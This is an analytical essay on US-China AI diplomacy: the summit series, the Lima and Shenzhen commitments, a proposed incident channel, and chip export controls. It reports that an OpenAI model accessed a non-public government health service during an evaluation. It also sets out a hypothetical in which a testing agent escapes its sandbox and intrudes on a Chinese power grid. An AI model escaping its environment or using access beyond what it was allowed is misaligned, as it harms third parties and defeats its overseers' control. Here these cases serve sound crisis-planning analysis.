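No summit has been able to bind anyone. The United States refused to sign in Paris and suffered no penalty, and the companies that missed their deadline lost only some goodwill. A rival can therefore learn almost nothing from a signature, because a government that secretly intended to race would sign a non-binding declaration as readily as one that intended to hold back. A law that restrained a country's own labs, or an invitation to foreign inspectors, would be much better evidence because the government would have to give something up.

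Chatham House doubts that governments will create lasting rules for AI before a crisis makes inaction worse for them than cooperation. If that is right, the summits may be most useful as preparation. Officials who had already met and agreed on terms could act faster after an accident, as long as someone had kept the work going in the meantime.

### Broad or narrow membership

Critics of large gatherings argue that countries can agree on less as more of them have to agree. Chatham House makes this criticism of the UN, where negotiators often settle for whatever nobody objects to. The New Delhi summit, which had a huge attendance and produced a mild declaration, fits this pattern. At the earlier Seoul summit, smaller groups of mostly friendly governments and selected companies made the most detailed promises of the series.

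The objection to a small group of friendly countries is that it leaves out the country whose behaviour matters most. The Seoul statement was more precise than the Bletchley one partly because China had not signed it, but that also meant it could not restrain China. This problem is worse for Pax Silica and the Shanghai organization, and some of Brookings' participants feared that together they would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two blocs.

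The size of the summits also explains less than the critics suggest. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the word "catastrophic". The American government changed between the Seoul and Paris summits. The new one opposed international rules in groups of any size, so a smaller meeting in New Delhi would not have changed its position.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tracks, so that the summits can stay open to many countries without neglecting frontier AI. It also proposes a permanent secretariat and technical meetings between summits, because each host currently sets its own agenda and improvises much of the organization. To affect a race, the frontier track would need to include both American and Chinese officials, even if that made its first agreements very modest. Switzerland could host both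 countries in Geneva, but the United States has so far shown little interest in an international forum that discusses limits.

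## What have the United States and China agreed directly?

The United States and China have agreed to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of these agreements limits what AI either country may build. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but the two governments have not said how it would work.

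### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their officials should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure".

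According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate had done. The American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more interested in managing specific dangers. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It required neither country to give anything up, and neither can check the other's launch systems. The pledge also allows AI to advise on the decision. If an AI warning system reports that missiles will land in ten minutes, the president still decides whether to launch, but the AI's report may largely determine that choice.

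### Beijing, May 2026

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". China announced a new AI dialogue afterwards, but the visit produced little else on AI. Four months later, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that the two countries had signed nothing on AI safeguards and that sales of the chips the United States had licensed for China were still stalled.

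Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American interest in talks. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was pulling ahead.

### The September agreement

The first round of the new dialogue took place in the United States just before Xi's state visit in September. China's commerce ministry described the round as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up an incident channel. Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

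Xi and Trump held talks at the White House on 24 September. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and insisted that AI stay under human control.

Each government then published its own version of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, and the Chinese one is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The other details differ slightly:

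| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general. This is not among the eight points on the Chinese list. In November, Chinese state media used the term when reporting Trump's remarks but kept "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. The difference could matter if a Chinese official took "SI incidents" to exclude those caused by an ordinary hacking agent.

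The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two countries' armed forces will conclude as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A Chinese spokesperson responded more warmly on 29 September, saying that Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

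### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC they had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

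The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an offensive. Both go beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

China's official account of the meeting does not confirm either rule. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times, but doesn't mention military decisions. Xi had said much the same in September, when nobody claimed a military agreement. The evidence for the commitment is therefore Bessent's statement. Neither side has explained how the commitment would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

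It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, and no clear public sign of a meeting had appeared by early December. The two presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but that was not a working session between officials.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known topic is trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of their tariff truce. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda. The United States has also asked the group not to govern AI, so any new commitment on AI would probably have to come from the two presidents.

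### What an incident channel needs

Bessent wants a channel through which each government can quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But most practical details are missing (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

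| Question | Publicly known | Still undefined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as an incident? | It must be serious and involve the sender's models | The threshold |
| Who sends the alert? | Either government | Which office, and how it learns of an incident at a company |
| Who answers? | Nothing | The staff, their hours and their authority |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Any duty to reply, investigate or hold back |

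The threshold for an alert is hard to set. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, a rule based on damage would not have required an alert, but a rule based on unauthorized access would have. The access rule seems better here, because the victim may notice an intrusion long before anyone knows how much harm it has done.

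A company will usually be the first to know that its model has escaped, so a government can send a prompt alert only if companies have to report the escape to it within an hour or two, at any time of day.

A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. A channel staffed by duty officers required to reply would be more dependable than one between ministers. The original link between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, carried written messages rather than speech, and its operators tested it every hour.

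A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union could be a model for how governments should respond after one alerts the other to an AI incident. It required each government to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and the weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless. An AI version could require the government sending the alert to shut down the model and the government receiving it to delay any retaliation for a few hours.

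### A runaway agent mistaken for an attack

Suppose an American lab is testing an AI agent that looks for software flaws. At 1 a.m. Beijing time, the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a company that runs part of China's power grid. The company's engineers see a fast, skilled intrusion from an American data centre, with no ransom demand. They have read that the NSA uses an American frontier model to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems, so they assume the United States is preparing to cut the power.

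By 3 a.m., Chinese commanders want to disable the data centre. If they do, American officials who have heard nothing from the lab will see an unprovoked attack on an American company, and may retaliate.

With a working channel, when the lab notices the escape at 2 a.m., it calls an American duty officer, who sends an alert at 2.30. The alert lists the addresses the agent is using, the flaw it exploited and the time the lab will cut the agent off, 3 a.m. The Chinese duty officer has the addresses blocked and asks the commanders to wait. The traffic stops at 3 a.m., as promised, and the lab's records follow later that day.

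The difficulty is that American spies who had been caught could send exactly the same message. Suppose Chinese officials start out 80% sure that the intrusion is deliberate. They expect the United States to send an alert after 90% of real accidents, but also to send a false one after 30% of deliberate attacks. The probability that they are under attack, given an alert, is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 57%.

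If they expected false alerts after only 5% of attacks, it would fall to 18%. So a government that once used the channel to cover up an attack would make its later warnings much less useful.

A missing alert would also raise suspicion, and with the first set of figures, Chinese officials who received none would become 97% sure of an attack. A channel could therefore make things worse if the lab was slow to notice what its agent was doing. The Chinese duty officer should be able to ask without waiting for an alert, and the American one should be able to reply "we don't know yet" without that counting as a confession.

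Experts in both countries take this danger seriously. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by EconoTimes, worries that the two governments have no shared criteria for giving notice or shared understanding of how to respond. A scholar at Tsinghua University, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, also warns that one country could mistake a malfunction for an attack. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic, but suggests a shared vocabulary and joint or parallel exercises for officials to rehearse such cases.

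Nationalization would make such an alert harder to send and harder to believe. If the agent came from a secret national project, the government would have to reveal the project to explain the accident. It would also have to convince its rival that an agent built and run by the state had acted without orders.

### Chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders were friendly but left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

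Bessent sees no conflict between the restrictions and the talks. He thinks that American labs must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that rival countries can still agree not to launch a major military operation without human involvement.

China can easily argue that the US chip controls undermine trust. Xi asked in September that the two countries not guard against each other, and the controls are the most visible way the United States does so. They also suggest to Chinese planners that Washington wants China to lose the race, whatever American officials say about shared risks. In the longer term, the controls encourage China to make its own chips, which Chinese commentators expect it to do, according to Asia Times. If China stopped buying foreign chips, its compliance with any future agreement that relied on sales records would be harder to check.

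Others value controls as a source of bargaining power. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, advised the United States in general terms to preserve its leverage over China and avoid strategic concessions. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind, so China still has a reason to want better chips. The United States could offer to sell China these chips in return for inspections or limits on training.

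So far it has not publicly made such an offer. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent admits that Chinese orders have been few. That may be because China wants something better, or because it would rather support its own chip makers. If China is favouring its own chip makers, American leverage is already weakening.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping export controls out of the dialogue. They propose a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable models. They also want both delegations to include real technical experts, whose role they think was part of the problem in Geneva. Excluding export controls would protect the talks from the trade dispute, but it would also prevent the two sides from exchanging access to chips for restraint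 on AI.

The record suggests that chip controls and talks about accidents can coexist. Biden tightened the controls again about two weeks after the Lima statement, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety three days after Trump's new restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Biden's strategy of competition would have been more dangerous without diplomacy. There is much less evidence that the two governments could negotiate limits on AI development while one was trying to deny the other the means to develop it.

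### The race or only its accidents?

Almost everything the two countries have agreed concerns accidents and the military use of AI. Either country could double its spending on AGI, start a secret national project or cut its safety tests in half without breaking a commitment. In the race model, the agreements don't change the front-runner's lead. They might slightly reduce enmity if officials came to trust one another, but they could also make national leaders more willing to race by persuading them that accidents are manageable.

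One item on Bessent's expected agenda, checks on advanced systems before their release, would address the race more directly. If both countries required these checks, both would slow down somewhat without either falling far behind the other. But China's public summary does not list them, and Trump again rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

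Limited agreements can be useful even if they don't end an arms race, and they can lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests that August, though the hotline may not deserve much credit for the ban, since both followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet arsenal still grew roughly tenfold over the next two decades, but the hotline gave the two governments a way to explain themselves while they went on building weapons.
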